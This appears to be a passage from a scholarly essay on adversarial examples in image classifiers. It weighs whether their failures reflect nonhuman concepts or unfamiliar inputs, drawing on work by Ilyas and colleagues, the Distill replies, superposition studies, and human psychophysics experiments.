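They also analyse a simple model with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. A similar but smaller example shows why the best classifier can be fragile. Suppose two measurements separate cats from dogs. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative because the cat and dog averages are two standard deviations apart in both. If the measurements vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its average for cats divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. A typical cat then scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.3, the score falls to −1 and the classifier labels the cat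 a dog. The same change to the first measurement would leave the score at 1.7.

This classifier has made no statistical mistake. It is fragile only because the attacker's limit treats a change of 0.3 as equally small in both measurements, while in the data that change is small for the first and huge for the second. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people chose the measure of size.

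### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they picked a target class and added a perturbation (of L2 size at most 0.5) that made the network assign the picture to that class. They then changed the picture's label to the target class, so a photograph of a cat perturbed towards "deer" was now labelled "deer". To a person, the new training set looked thoroughly mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unperturbed pictures with their true labels.

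When they chose the target classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%.

In a stricter version, the label always shifted to the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would call an ordinary cat a deer. Instead, the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%. Every picture labelled "deer" in its training set showed a cat, so whatever it learned that helped it recognise real deer came from faint perturbations.

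The same thing happened with larger photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 87.9% after training with random targets and 64.4% with shifted targets, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

Ilyas and colleagues checked that the procedure itself had not caused the result. They made the perturbations again with a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a network and train it to answer correctly anyway. This network relies less on fragile patterns, so perturbations made with it should carry less information about them. With shifted classes, a network trained on the new pictures gave the true label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, which showed that it had learned from the visible animals.

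The idea also explains transfer, because separately trained networks should pick up many of the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the shifted pictures. Adversarial images made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

### Removing the fragile patterns

In a second, converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training set so that it contained, as far as possible, only the patterns that this network used. For each original picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the network's last layer before the output, then gave it the original's label. They trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the normal way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard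 network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under attack (L2 limit 0.25) | Under attack (L2 limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Normal training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Normal training, pictures rebuilt with the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

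Normal training on the pictures rebuilt with the robust network produced a network that was much more resistant to adversarial images. Because only the data had changed, this result counts against any explanation based on network design alone, including one based purely on linearity.

The sturdier network was about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the control suggests that most of this loss came from rebuilding the pictures rather than from removing the fragile patterns. Rebuilding them with the standard network, which kept the fragile patterns, lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, only about two points less. Adversarial training on the original pictures gives a cleaner estimate of what the fragile patterns contribute, because it lowered accuracy by about four and a half points without any rebuilding. Fragile patterns therefore seem to add something to ordinary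 accuracy, but a network can reach most of that accuracy without them.

### From useful patterns to nonhuman concepts

These results supply the materials for a fairly explicit argument for the nonhuman-concepts reading:

1. An adversarial perturbation adds patterns that people cannot see and that the network treats as signs of another class.
2. Those patterns also predict the right class in ordinary photographs.
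3. Networks rely on them when they label ordinary photographs correctly.
4. A system that sorts things by signs people cannot perceive has different categories from ours, even where its labels match.

When a network labels a panda "gibbon", the mistake therefore comes from nonhuman categories it was already using. Ilyas and colleagues say that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, though they don't put the point about mistakes quite this way.

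In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain nothing useful at all. He trained a target network and ten other networks of the same design. He then searched for perturbations that made the target give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. In symbols, the search made this sum as small as possible:

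*L*(target, *x* + δ, wrong label) + average of *L*(other network, *x* + δ, right label)

Here *L* is the loss, which is small when a network gives the stated label. If a perturbation contained a pattern that was really correlated with the wrong class, the other networks would tend to respond to it too, so the search would avoid it.

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a standard attack. But they fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on his perturbed pictures gave the true label for 2.5% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. The unfamiliar-input reading predicts errors like these, which are peculiar to one network and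 unrelated to the class.

Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset with no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel (on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1). Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, and memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

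Ilyas's group accepted all of this. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they say they never meant that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, only that some do, so removing bugs will not solve the whole problem. Nakkiran himself concludes that standard attacks find features, while bugs are abundant for anyone who looks for them. The original argument therefore holds for standard attacks but not for adversarial images in general, and a wrong label alone does not show whether the perturbation used a feature or a bug.

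Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned what the second network had learned, suspecting that the perturbations contained faint traces of *visible* features. He trained a classifier on only ten simple features whose robustness he could prove mathematically. With random targets it reached 23.5% on ordinary pictures, so part of the second network's accuracy in that experiment probably has nothing to do with fragile patterns. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet figure. Against the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, the leak looks more serious.) With shifted classes the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so that stricter experiment is the one to rely on.

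Eric Wallace objected that the second network was copying the first, whose answers had determined the labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, since copying could have helped with ordinary pictures only if the copied patterns were useful there. In an example from their reply, a network links green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such labels would learn the same link and get some real frogs right. But people can see green too, so learning from labels that look wrong is not by itself a sign of anything nonhuman.

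It is harder to show that networks *rely* on fragile patterns in their ordinary work than to show that the patterns are useful. In the shifted training set, both the visible animal and the perturbation predicted the label, and the new network learned more from the perturbation. This apparent preference for fragile patterns may not extend to ordinary photographs, because an attacker had strengthened the patterns until they outweighed the animal, and no ordinary photograph of a cat contains deer patterns that strong. The preference also depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard perturbations under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the new network gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so the visible animals had more influence.

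People can perceive some of these patterns. Nakkiran suggests that an attack that makes a network mistake a dog for an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network confidently gave a chosen answer. For most networks the result still looked like noise, but for a few classes in the most robust networks, the changes produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer. These networks had evidently learned something about animal shapes that people would recognise. This weakens the inference from vulnerability to nonhuman concepts, since even the most robust networks remain vulnerable to attack. It weakens the inference less for standard networks, whose images showed no such shapes.

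### Buckner on artefacts

A pattern that predicts the label in new photographs is not just noise in the training set, but it might still not be a property of the things in the pictures. Buckner argues that some inscrutable features may be real patterns available only to "alien" perception, that others may be artefacts of deep learning, and that nobody yet has a theory for telling them apart.

One of his examples of an artefact is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers build a signal with a sudden jump by adding smooth waves together, the total overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, so it is useful for prediction, but someone who took it for part of the signal would get the signal's height wrong.

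Buckner thinks the question matters for science as well as for image classifiers. The program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins more accurately than specialists who had spent their careers on the problem. If such success depends on patterns too complicated for people to grasp, scientists would lose accurate predictions by discarding all of these patterns, but might draw false conclusions from by-products of the method if they trusted them all. He also asks whether predictions that give people no sense of understanding would count as scientific progress.

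In the transfer results, networks of several designs learned from the same perturbations, so the patterns are probably not artefacts of one design, though networks trained in similar ways could share artefacts. A pattern might also be in the data but unrelated to cats themselves, if it came from the way someone photographed the animals or shrank the pictures.

### Overlapping features

More recent work offers another way to explain the failures without alien concepts. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. Representing features this way, which researchers call superposition, causes little trouble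 as long as few of them are active at once.

An attacker can exploit overlap between feature directions. Suppose the direction for "fur" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for forty other features. Activating one of those by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "fur", and the network can learn to ignore a signal that small. Activating all forty by 0.1 adds 0.4. All of these features could be ones that people also use. Only their combination is strange, because it would hardly ever appear in a photograph.

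*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests the idea in three experiments. The first two used toy models trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred, because rarer features can share space with less error. In the first experiment, they trained thirty models with different feature frequencies and attacked each with changes about 10% as large as a typical input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for one dip in vulnerability at the point where features arrange themselves in opposite pairs.

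The second experiment tested the opposite direction of cause and effect. Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy models, and in one comparison the average overlap was twice as large in the non-robust model as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

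For the third experiment, they used versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, that had received different strengths of adversarial training. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and took a larger reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The error was smaller for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another explanation, but robust networks may discard fine detail, which could make their activity simpler to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap less. Because they couldn't change superposition directly in ResNet18, the evidence that it *causes* vulnerability comes only from the toy models.

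They also suggest that the result with seemingly wrong labels occurs because the perturbations activate useful features in unusual combinations, which a second network can learn from. This would require separately trained networks to have similar overlaps, since the other network could not learn from a combination that indicated "deer" in only one of them. If this explanation is right, a network could pass the test for useful fragile patterns without having any features that people lack.

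### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class, rather than which patterns it uses. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start with random noise and alter it step by step until the network's confidence passes 90%.

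They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions,

*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

When the samples vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, *d* is *k*. If the variance is 9 in one direction, 1 in another and 0 in the rest, *d* is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

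The other measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. These distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The second neighbour is typically about 3.5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only about 0.14% farther in 500. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates the number of dimensions when it is high, so Salvatore and colleagues report its results for networks as lower bounds.

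The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the network classifies exponentially many images as cats that people would not. They think this also explains adversarial images, since every photograph of a dog would lie close to a "cat" region that reaches almost everywhere.

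In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Two random images are about 512 apart by the same measure. The trend supports the argument, but even a distance of 50 is too large, because a perturbation within the usual limit has a squared size of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.

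They then tested 18 real networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had smaller participation ratios, down to about 250, and random images lay farther from their regions. The recognisable animals came from some of the smallest regions, with participation ratios of 80 for the deer, 133 for the dog and 140 for the horse in one network. No developer had trained any of these networks to reduce the number of dimensions, so the link was not simply built into their training. It is still a correlation, and adversarial training might cause both the robustness and the smaller regions.

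The comparison is uneven, however, because the human side consists of photographs from a dataset, while the network side includes anything the network would classify as a cat. People would also recognise drawings of cats, tinted cats and cats seen through static. Adding a little independent noise to every pixel of every cat photograph would leave the cats recognisable to people, but the set would then vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Given enough samples, the neighbour method would in principle count all of those dimensions.

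The participation ratio is less sensitive to this, because it gives little weight to small variations. Suppose cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, and someone adds noise with the same total variance. The ratio rises from 10 to only about 40. Using photographs therefore probably understates the human side, but not by enough to explain 3,060.

The sampling method is a bigger worry. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. A standard network needs only a tiny change before it confidently classifies noise as a cat, so the samples are still almost pure noise, and most of their 3,060 dimensions come from the starting noise. For the same reason, the two predictions about the 18 networks are not independent. If a network needs large changes before it classifies noise as a cat, the samples end up farther from the starting noise and also lose more of its dimensions. Salvatore and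 colleagues could fairly answer that nearly all possible images are noise, so noise is the right place to begin. They also found that distances measured from photographs closely tracked those measured from noise across networks. But then the main finding is that standard networks confidently classify noise, which is about as unfamiliar as an image can be.

Their control supports the same conclusion. They repeated the measurement on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. For "a photo of a bedroom" the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for real photographs. They then replaced the description with "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" and got a region of the same size. That string names nothing CLIP could have a strange concept of, so the size of the "bedroom" region is poor evidence that CLIP has a strange concept of a bedroom. The region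 may also leave out most ordinary photographs of bedrooms, because they set the threshold at a score of 0.6 and report that real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against vague descriptions (and noise about 0.25).

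## Experiments on whether people respond to adversarial inputs

Almost all the results on image classifiers come from tests on machines, but the nonhuman-concepts reading also implies that people do not use the patterns that mislead a network. Experimenters can check this by showing adversarial inputs to people. If a perturbation that pushes a network from "cat" towards "dog" also pushes people towards "dog", then the cause of the network's mistake is not wholly nonhuman.

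Which mistakes people make matters more than how many they make. Any noise that hides part of a picture will cause some mistakes, so a rise in errors alone is weak evidence that people and the network have anything in common. A shift towards the class the attacker chose is much harder to explain as an effect of noise. It would also count against the view that these failures show only unfamiliar inputs, because if the network's answer were just an accident of what its training left undetermined, people would have no reason to favour the same answer.

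### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Nobody can calculate an attack on a human brain directly, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images altered to fool neural networks would also fool people. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, since these are more likely to fool another network too. They also put a layer in front of the networks that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People can see a change that large, but they still recognise the animal in the picture if they have time to look.

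The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). The short exposure made people sometimes err even on unaltered pictures, so a small additional effect from altering them could be detected. It also left little time for signals to travel back from later to earlier stages of the visual system, a kind of feedback the networks lacked.

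As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This keeps the noise much the same but stops the attack from working on networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real attack than with the flipped one, as were 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of the 32 who sorted the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and estimates that the real attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

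Part of that rise may have occurred simply because the perturbation covered up some of what people needed to see, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge. Fifty other people who sorted the cats and dogs with unlimited time still made more errors with the real attack (13.5% against 8.9%).

Another condition in the 2018 experiment avoids this problem. Participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane that Elsayed and colleagues had perturbed towards "dog". If the perturbation only obscured the aeroplane, people would choose "dog" half the time. In all three groups, they chose the targeted class significantly more often than that, but the effect was reliable only for quicker responses. This is evidence of a shared pattern, but only for large perturbations and for people who barely saw the picture.

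### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) dropped the time limit and the imitation eye. They collected pictures that other researchers had made only to fool machines, and told 1,800 people online about a machine that sometimes "gives surprising answers". In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess what the machine had answered. Many of the pictures were fooling images, the computer-evolved patterns and coloured static that Shalizi discussed. The researchers who first made such images had described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

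In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) later calculated from the same data how often, on average, people's choices matched the machine's.

| Experiment | Pictures | Choice | People analysed | Average match | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | The same | Machine's first or second label | 181 | 61.6% | 50% |
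| 3a | The same | 48 labels | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | The same | 48 labels, with only the question "What is this?" | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 8 images of coloured static | Which image fits the label | 167 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | Which of nine other digits the machine saw | 164 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 73.5% | 50% |
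| 7 | 106 computer-modelled objects with a misleading texture | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 59.6% | 50% |

People beat chance every time, but the first result could come from crude cues. Someone who sees an orange-yellow blob will prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" on colour alone. Zhou and Firestone designed the second experiment to rule this out. The machine's second choice for the blob was "pretzel", also a curved golden object, and people still tended to prefer the machine's first choice.

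Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking *to be* a dog, and that people have separate concepts for the two. They don't claim that anyone spontaneously saw a bagel. Both the classifier and the participants in these experiments must pick a label from a list, whatever the image. On this account, the network's answer is odd mainly because it had no way to decline. This fits the unfamiliar-input reading quite well, as did the example of the aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

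Zhou and Firestone did not test people on the panda image that a classifier labeled a gibbon. They doubted that people could see a gibbon in it even if told the classifier's answer, but they attributed this to the limits of human eyesight rather than to a difference in concepts. Many such attacks make changes too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary monitor, so a person cannot respond to them.

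### How much agreement was there?

Instead of the averages in the table, Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. It was 98% in the first experiment and about 90% in the two with 48 labels. These percentages can be high even when people rarely match the machine. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures would match it once on average, so anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants who couldn't see the pictures would pass this test. None of the 335 actual participants matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

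Agreement also varied widely between pictures. When people chose from 48 labels, their agreement with the machine was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures. A few others actually depicted the object in the machine's label, such as a chain-link fence. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels by popularity for each picture, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average.

They then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each.

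In the first experiment, people chose among four labels for each of ten evolved patterns. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three were random. When Dujmović and colleagues picked other labels that shared some visible feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network called a picture containing a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been more than 99% confident with all of its 1,000 labels available.

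The second experiment used two evolved pictures for each of ten labels, which a separate group of 100 people had chosen as the most and least like the named object. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar pictures and significantly below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. The network's categories evidently included some pictures that people would group together and others that they would not.

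The third experiment compared kinds of fooling images and gave people ten labels to choose from. People chose the same label as the machine for about 26% of the images made to fool a classifier of everyday objects. Agreement was close to the 10% expected by chance for images made to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, and no better than chance for those that looked like static.

For the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new images of static by altering random pixels until a network was over 99% confident that each image showed a particular object. People saw three of these images at a time and had to pick the one that contained a named object, such as a robin. They did no better than the one in three expected from guessing, and they didn't identify any single image significantly more often than that.

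The fifth used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but when the rival labels were tempting, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time. (Chance was 25%. People had helped to choose the rival labels by naming what they saw in the pictures, which is probably why the result fell below it.)

eLife published this paper with its reviews, one of which was by Chaz Firestone. He argued that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, he wrote, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, however little each of them loses. He also objected that the tempting labels came close to "double-dipping", because the experimenters had picked labels that they thought fitted better than the machine's and then found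 that other people agreed.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that the makers of the images had claimed only that unrecognisable images were *possible*, and that this was still true. They added that Zhou and Firestone had gone well beyond the modest claim, with phrases such as "surprisingly universal agreement". The two sides also disagreed about what Zhou and Firestone had concluded. Firestone said that he and Zhou had always thought people made educated guesses from superficial features. Dujmović and colleagues answered that the bagel-and-pretzel experiment was meant to show the opposite. The 2019 paper supports them, since Zhou and Firestone wrote there that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

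The review also improved the experiments. In the first version, the experimenters chose the best and worst pictures themselves, and they brought in the group of 100 only after the reviewers complained. They added the pictures that fooled many networks after the reviewers asked whether networks even agreed with one another.

Firestone accepted that in the experiment with fresh static, people agreed with the network only at chance level. He again attributed this to the limits of the human eye, noting that attacks on networks with an imitation retina produce pictures people can decipher. Dujmović and colleagues reject this as a general explanation because the same evolutionary program made some patterns that people could interpret and others that they could not. Their objection holds for the patterns, as Firestone agreed, but not for the static, which may depend on finer detail. A fairer test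 would be to generate the static using a network with an imitation retina and show it to people again.

The averages are better evidence for choosing between the two explanations than the number of people who beat chance. People and networks share some cues, such as colour and repeated shapes, but these cues only narrow people's answers to a handful of labels, while they are enough to determine the network's answer. This could be because the network is extremely confident about pictures its training did not prepare it for, which would fit the unfamiliar-input explanation. It could also be because the network's category has the wrong members, which would fit the nonhuman-concepts explanation. The experiments with fooling images can't show which explanation is right, because none of them tests whether the same cues also determine the network's answer for ordinary photographs.

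Michael Lepori and Firestone made a similar case about sound. They used audio that speech-recognition software transcribes as a command but that listeners had reportedly heard as meaningless noise. People who could not write down the words could often tell the audio from matched sounds without speech, complete a common phrase after hearing its beginning in the audio, or solve a simple sum spoken in it. Transcription had therefore underestimated what people could hear. Asking people to name what is in a picture may likewise underestimate what they can see.

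### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

The earlier experiments had not tested the original kind of adversarial image, an ordinary photograph altered so slightly that it looks unchanged. Veerabadran and colleagues did so in three experiments with about 390 people each. Participants viewed two copies of the same photograph with different perturbations, for as long as they liked, and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Because both copies showed the same thing, participants could not choose based on the visible content, and chance was 50%.

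The three experiments differed in what the two copies were:

- In one, both copies showed, for example, a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. People picked the copy that networks preferred 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, but the perturbations might only have sharpened one cat and blurred the other.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation reversed from left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points. Here people might have been choosing the more distorted copy, though a further control suggested that they were not.
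- In the last, one copy had a perturbation towards one class and the other a perturbation towards a second class, such as "cat" and "truck". The experimenters asked some of the time which was more like a cat and some of the time which was more like a truck. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The last design is the most convincing because the pictures stay the same while the question changes. If participants chose by sharpness, distortion or a general preference for one copy, they would favour the same picture under both questions. The drawback is that the question is slightly absurd. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

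At the smallest change, in this last experiment, people chose the copy that networks would choose 52% of the time. That is what would happen if the perturbation decided 4 choices in every 100 and people guessed the other 96. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose the expected copy 85.3% of the time, which on the same arithmetic means that the perturbation decided about 71 choices in 100. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the attackers did not use this network's parameters any more than they used a brain's. (The network did resemble the ones they had used, of course.)

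The effect on people is small, but it doesn't come from only a few pictures. It grew with the size of the change to the picture and appeared for every class Veerabadran and colleagues tested. It also tended to be larger for pictures on which an independent network showed more bias, though these correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities involving many pixels at once, such as the way an edge continues across a picture, rather than overall brightness or contrast. They reach this view partly by elimination. Perturbations made with convolutional networks and with self-attention networks produced biases of 51.5% and 52.5%, with no reliable difference. Convolutional networks build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, somewhat as the visual cortex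 does, while self-attention networks compare distant parts directly. The convolutional networks' perturbations should therefore have been more effective if networks affected people because their design resembles the visual system.

When 396 people compared perturbations from the two kinds of network side by side, they preferred those from the self-attention network by 10 to 13 points over chance. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose whichever copy had the stronger edges in its perturbation. Edges are a plausible explanation, but the correlation was only 0.16, so they explain at most part of the preference. None of these experiments varied one statistic at a time to test which ones affected people's choices.

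These results count against the simplest version of each reading. The argument from fragile patterns to nonhuman categories assumed that people cannot perceive the patterns, but people responded to them in the right direction without knowing it. If the network's error were just an accident at a point its training had not covered, people would have shown no bias. The results suggest that people and networks pick up some of the same patterns but give them very different weights. This conclusion applies only to perturbations that fool many networks. Perturbations like Nakkiran's, which fool only one network, would presumably not affect people.

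### A stricter standard

Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos, who compare human and machine vision, have objected to calling any of this a human counterpart of adversarial examples. With an ordinary network, an attacker can turn practically any image into any chosen class by a tiny change. A true human counterpart would have to give an experimenter the same power over people. If *h*(*x*) is the class that a person names for image *x* when free to look at it properly, the requirement is roughly:

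for every image *x* and every class *c*, there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and *h*(*x* + δ) = *c*

The limit ε has to be small, or the experimenter could simply paint a dog over the cat.

None of the experiments described so far found an effect close to this. In the 2018 study, people with enough time still saw the right animal. In the 2023 study, they still saw an omelette, and showed a slight tendency to judge it as cat-like only when forced to compare images. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people made few errors when they classified single images, even with the largest perturbations.

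The strict standard is hard to apply because researchers usually decide that a network is wrong by asking what a person would say. If an attack changes the person's answer too, someone has to decide whether it fooled the person or turned the picture into a picture of something else. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by having people with unlimited time decide the true class. An attack that also worked on those people would require another standard of truth, such as what had been in front of the camera.

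Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo came closer to the strict standard in 2023 by designing images on adversarially trained networks, which are harder to fool. Perturbations from ordinary networks hardly affected what people reported seeing, but perturbations of the same limited size from the robust networks often changed it, and could steer it towards a class the experimenters had picked in advance. This suggests that robust networks depend on patterns that matter more to people, which agrees with the recognisable horses and dogs that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from their most robust networks. These results don't establish that a network that resists attack has acquired roughly human categories.

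### Robust networks that still disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four adversarially trained classifiers (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L) and searched for controversial stimuli, which are pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagree. When earlier researchers searched for such pictures pixel by pixel with two robust networks, people often couldn't recognize anything in the results. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, a program that generates pictures of objects from a list of numbers.

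For each picture they assigned class *A* to one network and class *B* to the other, and then adjusted 130 numbers to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log *f*(*A* | *x*) − log *g*(*B* | *x*)

Here *f* and *g* are the probabilities that the two networks give. The quantity approaches zero only if the first network is nearly certain of *A* and the second nearly certain of *B*. Of the 130 numbers, 128 controlled the details of the picture and two controlled how it mixed the classes. There were three pictures for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes (from eight, including lion, race car and container ship), for a total of 1,008.

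Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture. A person's choice matched the majority of the other nine about 86% of the time. The networks that the search had targeted matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time.

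These numbers are less damning than they look, because the average over the four networks had to be 50% whatever people chose. The two networks in each pair always disagreed, so a person's choice matched exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people much more often than the other. Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which imaginary people judged pictures as one of the networks did, and that network matched them at least 85.5% of the time. Real people's choices divided fairly evenly between the two networks in every pair. When they also took confidence into account, Reznik and colleagues found a weak correspondence with people for the two convolutional networks and no reliable one for the others.

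Networks that the search had not targeted give a better idea of the distance from people. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 other robust classifiers on all the pictures:

| Comparison on the same pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with another | 67.2% |

So even networks that nobody was trying to embarrass differed from people more than people differed from each other. But the last row counts against one version of the nonhuman-concepts reading. If robust networks shared a single alien way of sorting objects, they should agree with one another more than they agree with people, and they did not. (The pictures were ones on which some robust networks disagreed, which probably lowered the agreement among the rest.)

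The comparison is also biased against the networks, because the search looked for pictures on which networks disagree, not people. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have peculiar weaknesses that stay hidden because experimenters can't target an individual brain. The 14-point gap may therefore be larger than it would be on pictures chosen another way.

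Adversarial training made the four original networks more robust but did not remove the strange failure. They labelled 71% to 80% of test photographs correctly without an attack, and 42% to 62% under a strong attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4 of the 255 steps. The study shows that reducing the failure is not enough to make a network sort pictures as people do. Among the 17 other networks, the more robust ones were no closer to people in how they sorted pictures, though the group is too small to be sure.

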